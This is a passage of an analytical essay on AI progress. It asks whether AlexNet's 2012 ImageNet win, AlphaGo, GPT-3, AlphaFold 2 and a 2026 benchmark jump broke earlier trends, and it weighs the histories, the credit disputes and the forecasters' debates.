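These checks cannot rule out other causes that arose after 2012 and affected only AI, such as the success of AlphaGo or Google's own AI chips. Such causes are plausible because the estimated effect on technology companies was small until 2014 and much larger from 2016, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed also say that the usefulness of GPUs for deep learning was unanticipated before the contest. They quote a 2009 remark by Raina and colleagues that deep networks were too slow for large problems, but Raina and colleagues' main point was that GPUs could speed them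 up. Speech laboratories were also using deep networks before AlexNet won.

The growth of the conferences may have inflated the figures. On average, the 46 technology companies contributed to about 12% of the papers at a conference, but the formula predicts that they will contribute to only 7% of any additional papers. If an AI conference grew by 500 papers and the companies kept their 12% share, the method would count about 27 of their new papers as an effect of the 2012 contest. The error is in the opposite direction for universities ranked 201 to 300. Their average share was 10.6% and the formula predicts 12.6% of additional papers, so the same growth would look like a loss of ten papers. These averages cover all the conferences and years, so the calculation is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

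The increase in company research is still credible, because companies' share of papers rose at all ten AI conferences and stayed fairly level at most of the other conferences. The claim that companies crowded out lower-ranked universities is weaker, because "fewer" papers means fewer than the formula predicts, and a university could publish more papers every year and still fall short of that prediction.

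### Did the money buy the steeper slope?

ImageNet errors fell faster after 2012 than before, and the response to AlexNet may help explain why. A moderate gain could have attracted money that paid for the faster progress. Alternatively, convolutional networks might have improved at much the same pace with only the few people who already worked on them.

The order of events favours the second explanation for the first two or three years. AlexNet's gain came in a contest with six teams, before there was a breakthrough to react to. The next large cuts in error came before companies greatly increased their research and before the giant models of late 2015. The leading entries also did not depend on unusually large training runs. The table compares their compute with AlexNet's, using Epoch AI's estimates.

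| Network | Team and year | Top-5 error | Compute (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Toronto, 2012 | 16.4% | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | Google, 2014 | 6.7% | 3 |
| VGG | Oxford, 2014 | 7.3% | about 25 |
| ResNet | Microsoft, 2015 | 3.57% | 21 |

GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest with about three times AlexNet's compute, while compute for notable models was growing roughly 19-fold every two years. Oxford's entry used about eight times as much compute as GoogLeNet and did slightly worse, so better design evidently mattered more than the size of the training run.

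But money can also pay for better design. Estimates of this kind generally cover only the final training run, not failed experiments or salaries. Google and Microsoft employed the teams that won in 2014 and 2015. So Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that better algorithms contributed more than compute in those years doesn't show that the method improved independently of investment, because these companies were paying many of the people who improved it.

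A better comparison is between progress and effort. The number of teams in the contest rose from six in 2012 to 36 in 2014, while the yearly reduction in error, measured in logarithms, grew only from 0.45 to 0.56. If progress had been proportional to the number of teams, the error in 2014 would have been below 1%. Most of the newcomers may have made no difference, or the easy improvements may have run out, so that the field needed six times as many teams to keep up its pace. The contest results fit both explanations. The number of teams is also a crude measure of effort, since a team could be one consultant or a large company laboratory.

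To separate these explanations, researchers would need a change in spending that was unrelated to recent results. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is a possible case. Sevilla and colleagues mention it as one reason why the compute of the largest models may have grown more slowly, and note that GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. If scores improved more slowly during the shortage only in the parts of AI that needed the most GPUs, that would be good evidence that money was driving progress by then. It would be weaker evidence about 2012 to 2014, when a university team could still compete for first place with a few graphics cards.

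## Memoirs and histories, and the story of overnight success

Most people know the 2012 contest from books, interviews and news of prizes. These sources often simplify it to the story that one team converted a whole field by winning one contest. *The GPU Gambit That Launched a Revolution*, an online account, claims that researchers had to abandon their old methods "overnight". Longer histories correct much of this, but disagree about who mattered most and when the story began.

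### Five histories

*Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz (2021), tells the story through its personalities. According to Chace's *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*, Metz drew on 400 interviews from eight years of reporting and did another 100 for the book. The book opens with Hinton, and its first chapter goes back to 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University demonstrated the Perceptron, an early neural network, to a reporter. After about fifty examples, it could nearly always tell whether a card had its mark on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which funded Rosenblatt, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious. By the early 1970s the idea was "all but dead".

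Metz's history covers more than half a century, but his publisher's summary reduces it to the story of a technology that was on the fringe until "two researchers changed everything". A reviewer quoted on Book Marks' *Genius Makers* page praises the portraits and the lack of technical detail, but expects many people to "feel left out". Such a book is better at showing what the participants wanted and remembered than at showing how much of AlexNet's success came from chips, data or technique.

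Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, tells the story of the dataset. Li writes, as quoted in Understanding AI, that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". This may be true of computer vision researchers, but speech laboratories had been using deep networks for three years. The Lugano group had also presented its networks at CVPR, a vision conference, three months before AlexNet was presented in Florence.

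Timothy Lee's essay for Understanding AI presents Hinton, Huang and Li as visionaries who defied received opinion. Crediting three people is better than crediting one, because AlexNet needed all three contributions. But by Lee's own account, Huang and Li were not thinking about neural networks when they started CUDA and ImageNet. When Hinton told Nvidia that he had just recommended its cards to a thousand researchers and asked for a free one, the company refused. The three were persistent, but they did not share a vision of AlexNet. Lee also leaves out the Lugano group's contest wins. A reader argues in a comment below the essay that received opinion was right about each ingredient, since only the combination worked. That goes too far, because neural networks on GPUs had already won contests with much smaller datasets.

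In his account *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) writes that the Lugano network "triggers" the revolution. He dates its four wins from 15 May 2011 to 10 September 2012 and AlexNet to December 2012, but December is when the AlexNet paper came out. The contest result was public by October, so only weeks separated Lugano's fourth win from AlexNet's. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, wrongly puts all four Lugano wins in 2011. Schmidhuber's account corrects the usual story's neglect of his group, but it keeps the idea that one team's network started the revolution.

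In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) study a much longer rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, in which programmers write down rules and facts for a machine to reason with. They collected about 106,000 papers on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic methods and compared how many publications each group cited. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI from the early 1960s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s.

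By this measure, the comeback started more than 15 years before AlexNet. However, Cardon and colleagues collected the papers in 2018 and seem to have sorted the cited works by publication year. If so, deep learning papers written after 2012 would have raised the figures for the 1990s whenever they cited work from that decade. One researcher they interviewed remembered the years from 1995 to 2007 as "a colossal winter" for neural networks.

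AlexNet competed directly with support vector machines, which also learned from data, rather than with symbolic programs. Cardon and colleagues describe the main argument between supporters of the two methods. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, like finding the lowest point of a single valley, so training is guaranteed to find the best solution. Training a neural network is like searching a landscape with many valleys, and it can end in a poor one. Supporters of neural networks replied that the guarantee mattered less than the results. In 2007, after NIPS (now NeurIPS) had rejected their papers, they organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun's talk was called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

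The story of overnight success leaves out these years of campaigning. But all three of the study's interviews were with French researchers who took part in the revival, so it mostly presents the sceptics' views through people who had disagreed with them or had since changed sides. According to its reference list, LeCun gave his talk at an official NIPS workshop, which suggests that the field had not shut the group out completely.

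### The popular version, part by part

| Part of the story | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Partly supported | Only Toronto made the leap on ImageNet, but other groups had already won with deep networks |
| One contest | Partly supported | The 2012 result changed image recognition, but speech researchers had switched because of their own results |
| One night | Contradicted | The network took about a year of work, and some experts doubted the result at first |
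| A field converted | Supported for computer vision | Most entrants to the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks |

The website A History of AI takes the first claim to an extreme, saying that deep learning "started in a bedroom in Toronto". According to Hsu, Krizhevsky did train AlexNet in a bedroom at his parents' house. But deep learning did not start there, and the team was not working in isolation. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* credits an international collaboration, led by Hinton, that had the time and money to pursue the idea. The money came from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that also supported LeCun and Bengio.

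The popular version also obscures who did what on the Toronto team. Hinton joked to Hsu that Sutskever had the idea, Krizhevsky made it work, and he himself "got the Nobel Prize". Sutskever thought networks would improve with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended GPU code he had already written for CIFAR-10, then spent a year adjusting and retraining the network.

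The most colourful account of Florence is from a computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed anonymously in March 2018. In his telling, Hinton locks Krizhevsky in a room until the network works, and Krizhevsky then astonishes the leading figures in the field, although he "didn't understand anything at all". The researcher gives the other teams' error rates to two decimal places, but he puts the best of them at 27.03% when it was 26.2%. He also says AlexNet had 100 million weights, when it had 60 million. Krizhevsky was hardly a novice, since he had trained convolutional networks on GPUs before he started on ImageNet.

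The researcher's account is more useful for the audience's reaction. He remembers senior people objecting that the method would not work for recognising objects in some circumstances, and someone asking whether the network would still work if the image moved. This fits Hsu's statement that veteran researchers "weren't convinced". Such doubts were reasonable after a single result. To settle them, other laboratories had to try the method themselves, and most of the 2013 entrants did. Hsu writes that neural networks went from appearing in almost none of the leading computer vision papers before AlexNet to appearing in almost all of them afterwards.

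### Why the short version spread

The ImageNet result was easier to explain than the earlier successes because the contest ranked every entry by one number, and AlexNet led by about ten points. In speech recognition, the size of the gain depended on which older system was used for comparison. The Lugano group's wins came in several specialised contests, and its lead over older methods on traffic signs was only about three points.

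Journalists continued to use ImageNet error rates to describe a race between companies. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Artificial Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) compared Baidu's error of 4.58% with Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. Baidu's lead over Google was 240 images out of 100,000. A cheating scandal involving Baidu soon followed, and The Conversation objected to treating machine learning as a sport.

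The Florence workshop also gave writers a memorable scene, in which a little-known student spoke to a crowded room and LeCun stood up to declare a turning point. A gradual change in the methods of many laboratories provides no such scene.

Prizes drew attention to even fewer people. The 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, went to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton. Krizhevsky and Sutskever received neither. The Nobel announcement, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), cites work that enabled machine learning with neural networks, not the ImageNet win in particular. A reader who knows Hinton mainly for AlexNet could easily miss the difference. Hinton called the prize a recognition of "a large community", according to the University of Toronto's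 *In his words*. In the university's *One of the great minds of the 21st century*, he says that his late colleague David Rumelhart should have won it.

Companies have used the story to introduce their products or their industry. Pinecone, which sells databases for AI programs, traces the deep learning revolution to one day, 30 September 2012, in its article *AlexNet and ImageNet*. Nvidia, whose chips trained AlexNet, promoted a podcast about Metz's book with Finkle's post *In ‘Genius Makers’ Cade Metz Tells Tale*, which calls the book "Moneyball for deep learning". A company explaining its product has little reason to mention earlier contests and rival claims, though a commercial motive does not make the story false.

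The short version is right that few people outside the specialist groups had noticed the earlier results. Even Karpathy left Lugano's network out of his 2011 post on CIFAR-10. Hsu says Lugano's wins did not change computer vision because the datasets were smaller. Schmidhuber points out that even the New York Times mentioned the traffic-sign win, but a newspaper mention is much weaker evidence of influence than a change in other laboratories' methods. The journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *Story behind ImageNet*, puts the claim more carefully than most. He writes that if the AI boom could be attributed to one event, it would be the announcement of the 2012 results.

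### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber's complaints go well beyond the 2012 contest. In his 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he wrote that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cited each other heavily but failed to credit the field's pioneers. His main example was Alexey Ivakhnenko, whom he calls the father of deep learning. AlexNet used rectified units and dropout. Schmidhuber traces the first to 1969 and a relative of the second to 1990, and objects that the AlexNet paper cites neither source.

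In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique of the Honda Prize, which Hinton had won the year before. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that he found six false or misleading attributions in the prize's press release, including the invention of backpropagation.

Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the team's first publications did not cite these predecessors because the team did not know the history. Hinton claimed credit only for showing clearly that backpropagation could learn "interesting internal representations", which he said made it popular. He added that the press had given him too much credit.

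Schmidhuber and Hinton agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Schmidhuber's rule, as quoted by Synced, is that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. Anyone who reinvents a method must say so after learning of the earlier work. Under that rule, Hinton deserves credit for popularising backpropagation. They still disagree mainly about whether Hinton and his colleagues acknowledged their predecessors clearly and soon enough.

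Hinton's Nobel Prize reopened the argument over credit. Marcus wrote in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* that the citation seemed to reward Hinton for inventing backpropagation, and he quoted a neuroscientist who credits Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis instead. But the academy's announcement refers to a method that finds properties in data on its own. That description fits the Boltzmann machine, an early network Hinton worked on with Terry Sejnowski, better than backpropagation. Wadhwa (2024) argues in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* that the real problem is how society rewards innovation.

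Schmidhuber made his most serious accusation in March 2025. In the mailing-list thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (Juergen, 2025), he called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and alleged that Hopfield and Hinton had republished methods developed by Ivakhnenko and the Japanese researcher Shun'ichi Amari without citing them. Hinton had said his 2020 reply would be his last word on the backpropagation dispute.

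A missing citation shows that someone did not receive credit, but it does not prove copying. For example, Cardon and colleagues list versions of backpropagation from 1970, 1974 and 1985, all before the 1986 paper that made it popular. When several people publish the same method over 16 years, independent rediscovery is a plausible explanation. Judging the separate allegations about Ivakhnenko's and Amari's work requires a close comparison of the papers.

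The dispute over 2012 partly confuses being first with being influential. Lugano's wins came first, but to show that they triggered the revolution, Schmidhuber would need evidence that they led other researchers to change their methods. Researchers in Chinese handwriting recognition may have done so. In the ImageNet challenge, entrants rushed to convolutional networks after AlexNet's win.

### How a shortened history becomes a leap

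Leaving out the earlier results can make AlexNet look like a much larger discontinuity. An online retelling, *AlexNet 2012 the breakthrough nobody saw coming*, says that yearly improvements had typically been "fractions of a percentage point" and calls a gain of ten points in one year "impossible". It reports an error of about 26% for the best programs of both 2010 and 2011, but the 2010 winner's error was 28.2%, so the gain in 2011 was 2.4 points. If progress had been half a point a year, a ten-point gain would have put AlexNet 19 years ahead of trend, almost twice AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Based on the official scores, it was 2.9 years ahead.

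Another common mistake is to credit the 2012 breakthrough with results it did not produce. In a review of *Genius Makers*, Warwick writes, "Suddenly, the barrier in AI research was broken", and names a 2012 paper as the key. He then lists the defeat of the world's top chess players among deep learning's achievements. But the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and the best programs' ratings had risen smoothly for decades. Warwick therefore presents part of this gradual progress as the result of one sudden advance.

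## AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 measured the same way

People who call AlexNet a leap often mention three later results alongside it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional players of the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The three fields recorded their earlier progress in different ways, and the records for Go and proteins are much longer than the single year of progress that preceded AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge.

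### Thirty years of Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones, so players measure differences in skill by the number of extra stones that would make the game even. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware could account for around half of this. She published the figure almost two years before AlphaGo's first match, so nobody could have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

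*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, charts public games between people and leading programs. The trend is rough because, according to the site, the human ratings came from several incompatible systems and the programs ran on very different machines. At the end of 1997, the best program won two of three games against strong young Taiwanese players who gave it an 11-stone handicap. The site's estimate for that performance is 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade. By 2012 the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan, nine or ten stones higher. That is only about two thirds of a stone a year, but the trend deserves little weight because its starting point rests on three games.

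From 2006, the leading Go programs chose moves by playing out many partly random games from each position and favouring the moves that tended to win. AlphaGo kept this search and added two convolutional networks. One suggested promising moves, so the search could skip most others. The second estimated who was winning, so the program relied less on random games. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

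Paul Christiano estimated how far ahead of trend Go programs had jumped in a 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects sudden leaps. Christiano used Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of their games. He estimated that Go programs had gained around 200 points a year, and that DeepMind's best program of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which puts AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of trend.

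The table applies his estimate to the earlier versions too. The ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who gave every program five seconds a move. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Chips used to play | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 3 |
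| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 11 |

AlphaGo was three to five years ahead of trend in the two matches that made it famous, about as far ahead as AlexNet. Most of its lead came after those matches. From October 2015 to January 2017, its rating rose by about 1,400 points a year, seven times the previous pace, so the trend in Go steepened as well as jumped.

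Christiano thought 11 years was somewhat too high, because faster hardware accounted for at least two of them and a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate its progress. His final best guess was about ten years. His first estimate in the same conversation was five or six years, based on stones instead of Elo.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a scale on which AlphaGo's result seemed predictable. He was wrong about the graph, since Grace's report predates AlphaGo. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had really played at 5 dan under ordinary conditions, and if they were weaker, AlphaGo's lead was larger. This is a better objection because the ratings were so inconsistent.

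Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, agrees with Yudkowsky on this case and writes that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines". He gives no calculation, but Google Research's *AlphaGo* partly supports the claim. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs and could beat them even after giving them four free moves. That four-stone handicap equals about four years of progress at the rate before AlphaGo.

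Whether Go passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold depends on what counts as one event. Christiano's best guess puts AlphaGo Zero right at the threshold, but DeepMind got there in several steps over two years, and no single step in the table amounted to ten years of progress. Alexander's description fits the whole period better than it fits the match against Lee Sedol.

### What DeepMind spent

Christiano attributes the jump to the fact that hardly anyone had invested in Go before. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the first game against Lee Sedol, contains details that support this explanation. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people built Facebook's rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, whereas programs at one computer Go event in November 2014 had run on laptops with two processor cores.

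Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, equal to at least four years of progress at the old rate. Brundage notes that with a single GPU, it would have rated only slightly above the best earlier programs. He adds that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap. This is a hardware overhang, which would have kept growing until someone used it.

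Extra hardware does not explain the later versions' strength as easily. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after training for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. The larger version in the table trained for 40 days on 29 million games, so computation still mattered, but the design was also better. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that switching to a residual network, a design developed for labelling photographs that had won the 2015 ImageNet challenge, added over 600 points, equivalent to about three years of progress on the old Go trend.

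Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he says the earlier Go trend and DeepMind's huge increase in spending were a big part of his reasoning. A bet is better evidence than a later claim to have predicted the result. However, Shulman already knew the result against Fan Hui, and he reasoned that DeepMind would not have arranged the match without a good chance of winning. His success shows that an outsider could predict the second match from the first, which is easier than predicting AlphaGo itself.

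Shulman also says that measured progress in software is not so jumpy that ten years of gains arrive in one. Go came closer to such a jump than his remark suggests, if Christiano's estimate of ten years is right and DeepMind made most of the gain in about two.

### Who thought it was a decade away

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that people had thought the defeat of a professional player was "at least a decade away". This sentence is about expectations, but readers have sometimes taken it as a measurement of the trend. It is also only partly true of the expectations. Several people had named a date for when programs would match top players:

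| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | 2007 | About ten years | About right |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years | One year too early |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | About eight years too late |
| Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs | 2015 | Five years at most | Right |

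Coulom's forecast became famous. He gave the forecast to Wired magazine, in an article quoted in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), and added that he did not like to make predictions. Wired's writer thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Christiano complains that DeepMind's publicity made too much of one expert's bad forecast, and Brundage knew of no systematic survey of experts on the question.

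Yamashita's predicted date was the closest. He extended the existing trend until it reached the level of the best players, which anyone could have done. Progress then slowed for a few years, so he might have predicted a later date if he had done this again in 2014. Hsu was right about the date, but partly for the wrong reason, because he expected random playouts to have no significant role in beating the best players, and AlphaGo used them.

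A reader of *The Mystery of Go* asked in May 2014 whether anyone had tried playing Go with deep networks and learning from rewards, which became the two main ingredients of AlphaGo. He thought the combination would be interesting to watch but would not match the best existing programs. He underestimated it, much as Karpathy had underestimated deep networks on CIFAR-10.

### GPT-3's loss and its abilities

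A language model such as GPT-3 assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the loss is 1.39, and if p is always 1/2, it is 0.69. Developers train the model to make the loss as low as possible.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many smaller models and found that the loss fell by a regular amount as compute grew:

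loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Four months later, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described GPT-3 and reported that a similar curve had continued over another hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations, so GPT-3's loss did not jump relative to compute.

The jump in compute came from higher spending. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, and Yudkowsky puts the cost of training it at $12 million. A trend over time can therefore show a jump where a trend over compute does not. The Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, is an old test of language models. It is scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words still in contention for each prediction, so lower is better. A strong neural network scored 78.4 in 2014,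 GPT-2 scored 35.8 in early 2019, and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in May 2020. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3 was about two years ahead of the trend set by the two earlier scores. This estimate is a little generous, because the 2014 network learned only from the small Treebank collection, while the GPT models learned from vast amounts of other text.

GPT-3 surprised users with what it could do at its lower loss. When users showed it a few examples of a task, such as translating a sentence or writing code for a web page, it could often produce a correct one itself, though nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. The clearest numbers are for arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a model with 13 billion weights got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the full model, with 175 billion, got them all right. The scaling formula predicts that the larger model's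 loss should be only about 12% lower.

A forecaster could have used the formula to predict the loss almost exactly without knowing how large a model had to be to learn to add. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the 2021 discussion by asking how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in kind that many people said they felt. Christiano answered that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot, and that GPT-3 was still "really dumb".

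Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who also took part, challenged Yudkowsky for citing GPT-3 in support of his own view when the scaling research had predicted its performance. He conceded that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for Christiano's view and for that of Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, because their theories had predicted more specifically than his that it would work so well. He also warned that each time a trend continues, it is only slight evidence for a theory of steady trends, while a break in a trend is much stronger evidence against it.

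Yudkowsky also said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 stayed on the benchmark trends but did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected scores and human impressions to keep moving together. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from far smaller training runs, and most users found the model much more capable. Both facts favour Shulman's view, though Yudkowsky had only said the other outcome was possible.

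### Protein structures in 2018 and 2020

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of the chain that a program puts in nearly the right place. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with a laboratory result.

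Programs predict a protein's shape best when they can copy from a similar protein whose shape is known, so the most informative scores are for proteins with no such relative. According to a chart DeepMind published, the best team's median score on these proteins was in the thirties or low forties in every contest from 2006 to 2016. It rose to just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part, and to 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2.

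The trend is so flat that the size of the 2018 jump, measured in years of progress, is almost arbitrary. At an assumed one point a year, a gain of about 19 points in two years is 17 years ahead of trend, and at zero points a year it is infinitely far ahead. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, judged in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that DeepMind had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, which would put it only two years ahead.

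Progress on an intermediate step helps explain the difference. Many programs first predicted which parts of the folded chain would touch, then built the shape from those predictions. According to the contest's assessors, the best precision on the first step rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. The field was already speeding up when DeepMind joined it, although the score for finished shapes hardly showed this before 2018.

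AlphaFold 2 then added about 28 points. That put it around 16 years ahead of the average trend since 2006, when the best score was about 40, but only one year ahead if the 2018 result had already started a new trend. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two departures in a row before starting a new trend gives the larger figure, but by 2020 a forecaster who had followed the contest would have had good reason to expect another large gain. Alexander also briefly calls AlphaFold a discontinuity, without distinguishing between the two versions.

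Specialists were astonished in both 2018 and 2020. AlQuraishi's 2018 post was subtitled "What just happened?". In 2020 John Moult, a founder of the contest, said that "in some sense the problem is solved", and the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. Ramakrishnan's remark has the same weakness as the famous sentence about Go, because he was speaking after the result about what other people had expected. Some biologists also objected to the word "solved", since the program predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it.

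DeepMind, a well-funded company, had entered a contest that university laboratories had dominated. AlQuraishi criticized drug companies for investing so little in the problem when they had more to gain from solving it. DeepMind said it trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks, which was modest for a leading program in 2020. It seems to have spent most of the money on people and design.

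After AlphaFold 2, scores had little room to rise faster because they were already close to the accuracy of experiments. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, where many of the best teams built on AlphaFold 2. Researchers turned to harder problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together.

### One benchmark or many

Large jumps on single benchmarks have become common, and an extreme one came in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

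The gain can't be converted into years of progress at the earlier rate, because the test had no earlier trend. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that current programs fail, so scores on a new benchmark usually start near zero and have a long way to rise. How sudden the rise looks also depends on the scale. In percentage points, progress was about three times as fast after July as before. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, progress was nearly steady, at about 1.1 a month before July and 1.0 a month afterwards.

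The set-up affected the score more than those six weeks of progress did. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. That is 37 points above the 62.7% it scored with the other set-up, which the ARC Prize Foundation treats as the figure to compare with other models. The gain from July to September was under 33 points.

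Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose less sharply over about the same period, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of that trend.

Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Imagine a model whose ability rises by 15 points a year, and a test on which it scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Its score follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top:

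score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (ability − difficulty)))

The table shows one invented test with a difficulty of 160, and the average of five tests with difficulties of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180.

| Month | Ability | Score on one test | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 155 | 18% | 40% |
| 8 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 82% | 60% |
| 16 | 170 | 95% | 70% |

The score on the single test rises from 18% to 82% in eight months, while the average gains 10 points every four months throughout. At any moment, one or two tests are in the fast part of their curves and the rest are too hard or too easy, with harder tests entering the fast part as easier ones leave it. If all five tests were equally difficult, the average would jump too. Epoch AI's index is more elaborate than an average because it estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together,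 but it uses the same kind of curve.

An index can also hide a leap in one skill. If someone in 2012 had averaged the ImageNet score with 19 other tests that improved as usual, AlexNet's extra 7 points beyond the previous year's gain would have raised the average by only 0.35 points. The index would have been a fair guide to AI as a whole, but it would not have shown whether computers could label photographs. A change that affects many tests at once does show up in an index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a kink in April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew about 90% faster than before.

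### The four cases compared

The largest figures come from Go and protein structure, which had attracted relatively little investment before DeepMind arrived. OpenAI was already deliberately scaling up its models when it built GPT-3, and GPT-3's loss stayed on the predicted curve. This fits Christiano's view that big jumps are rarer in fields that have already attracted heavy investment. AlexNet fits less well, because its team used only two graphics cards and didn't outspend its competitors, although few teams had entered the ImageNet challenge before 2012. Christiano names AlexNet as the best example of an early prototype that changed people's views very quickly, and thinks later advances in deep learning have been bigger but less surprising. Four cases are too few to test whether big jumps are rarer after heavy investment, especially since people remember these four because they were startling.

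| | AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo (2015–16) | GPT-3 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Top-5 error | Elo rating | Loss; Penn Treebank perplexity | GDT on the hardest proteins |
| Earlier trend | One year | About 30 years | A curve against compute; about five years of perplexity scores | Flat for ten years, then a large gain in 2018 |
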